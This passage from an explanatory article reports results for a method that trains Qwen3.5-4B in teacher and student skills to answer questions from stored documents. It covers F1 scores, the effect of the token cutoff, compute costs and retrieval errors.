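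They trained these two skills on only 270 documents, using Qwen3.5-4B, and tested them on documents that the model had not seen. The scores are F1, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer:

| Qwen3.5-4B | Two sets of questions used in training | Eight other sets |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| Stored document, no skills trained | 23.4 | 30.1 |
| Stored document, teacher trained | 24.2 | 39.7 |
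| Stored document, student trained | 34.6 | 41.8 |
| Stored document, both trained together | 44.2 | 47.2 |
| Full text in the context, no skills trained | 46.7 | 42.5 |

Training the student helped more than training the teacher, and training both together helped most. The comparison with the full text is less fair than it looks, because the researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. The rewards at the start of training imply that at least four in ten of the student's attempts ended without a usable answer. Part of the gain probably came from learning to finish within the limit, which the model reading the full text had no chance to learn.

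On a machine with eight graphics chips, storing a new document took 34 seconds on average and nearly 14 minutes for the longest conversations. Each question then needed a prompt of about 100 tokens, compared with up to 23,500 for the full text. Training the two skills took 37 hours, but a developer only has to do it once per base model.

Yan and colleagues also used a search to choose which stored document to load. Average scores hardly changed on the two familiar sets and fell by about 3 points on the others. Most of that drop came from a set of research papers, where the search found the right paper for only 32% of the questions. With the text itself in the context, the same search results lowered the score on those papers from 26.6 to 14.6.
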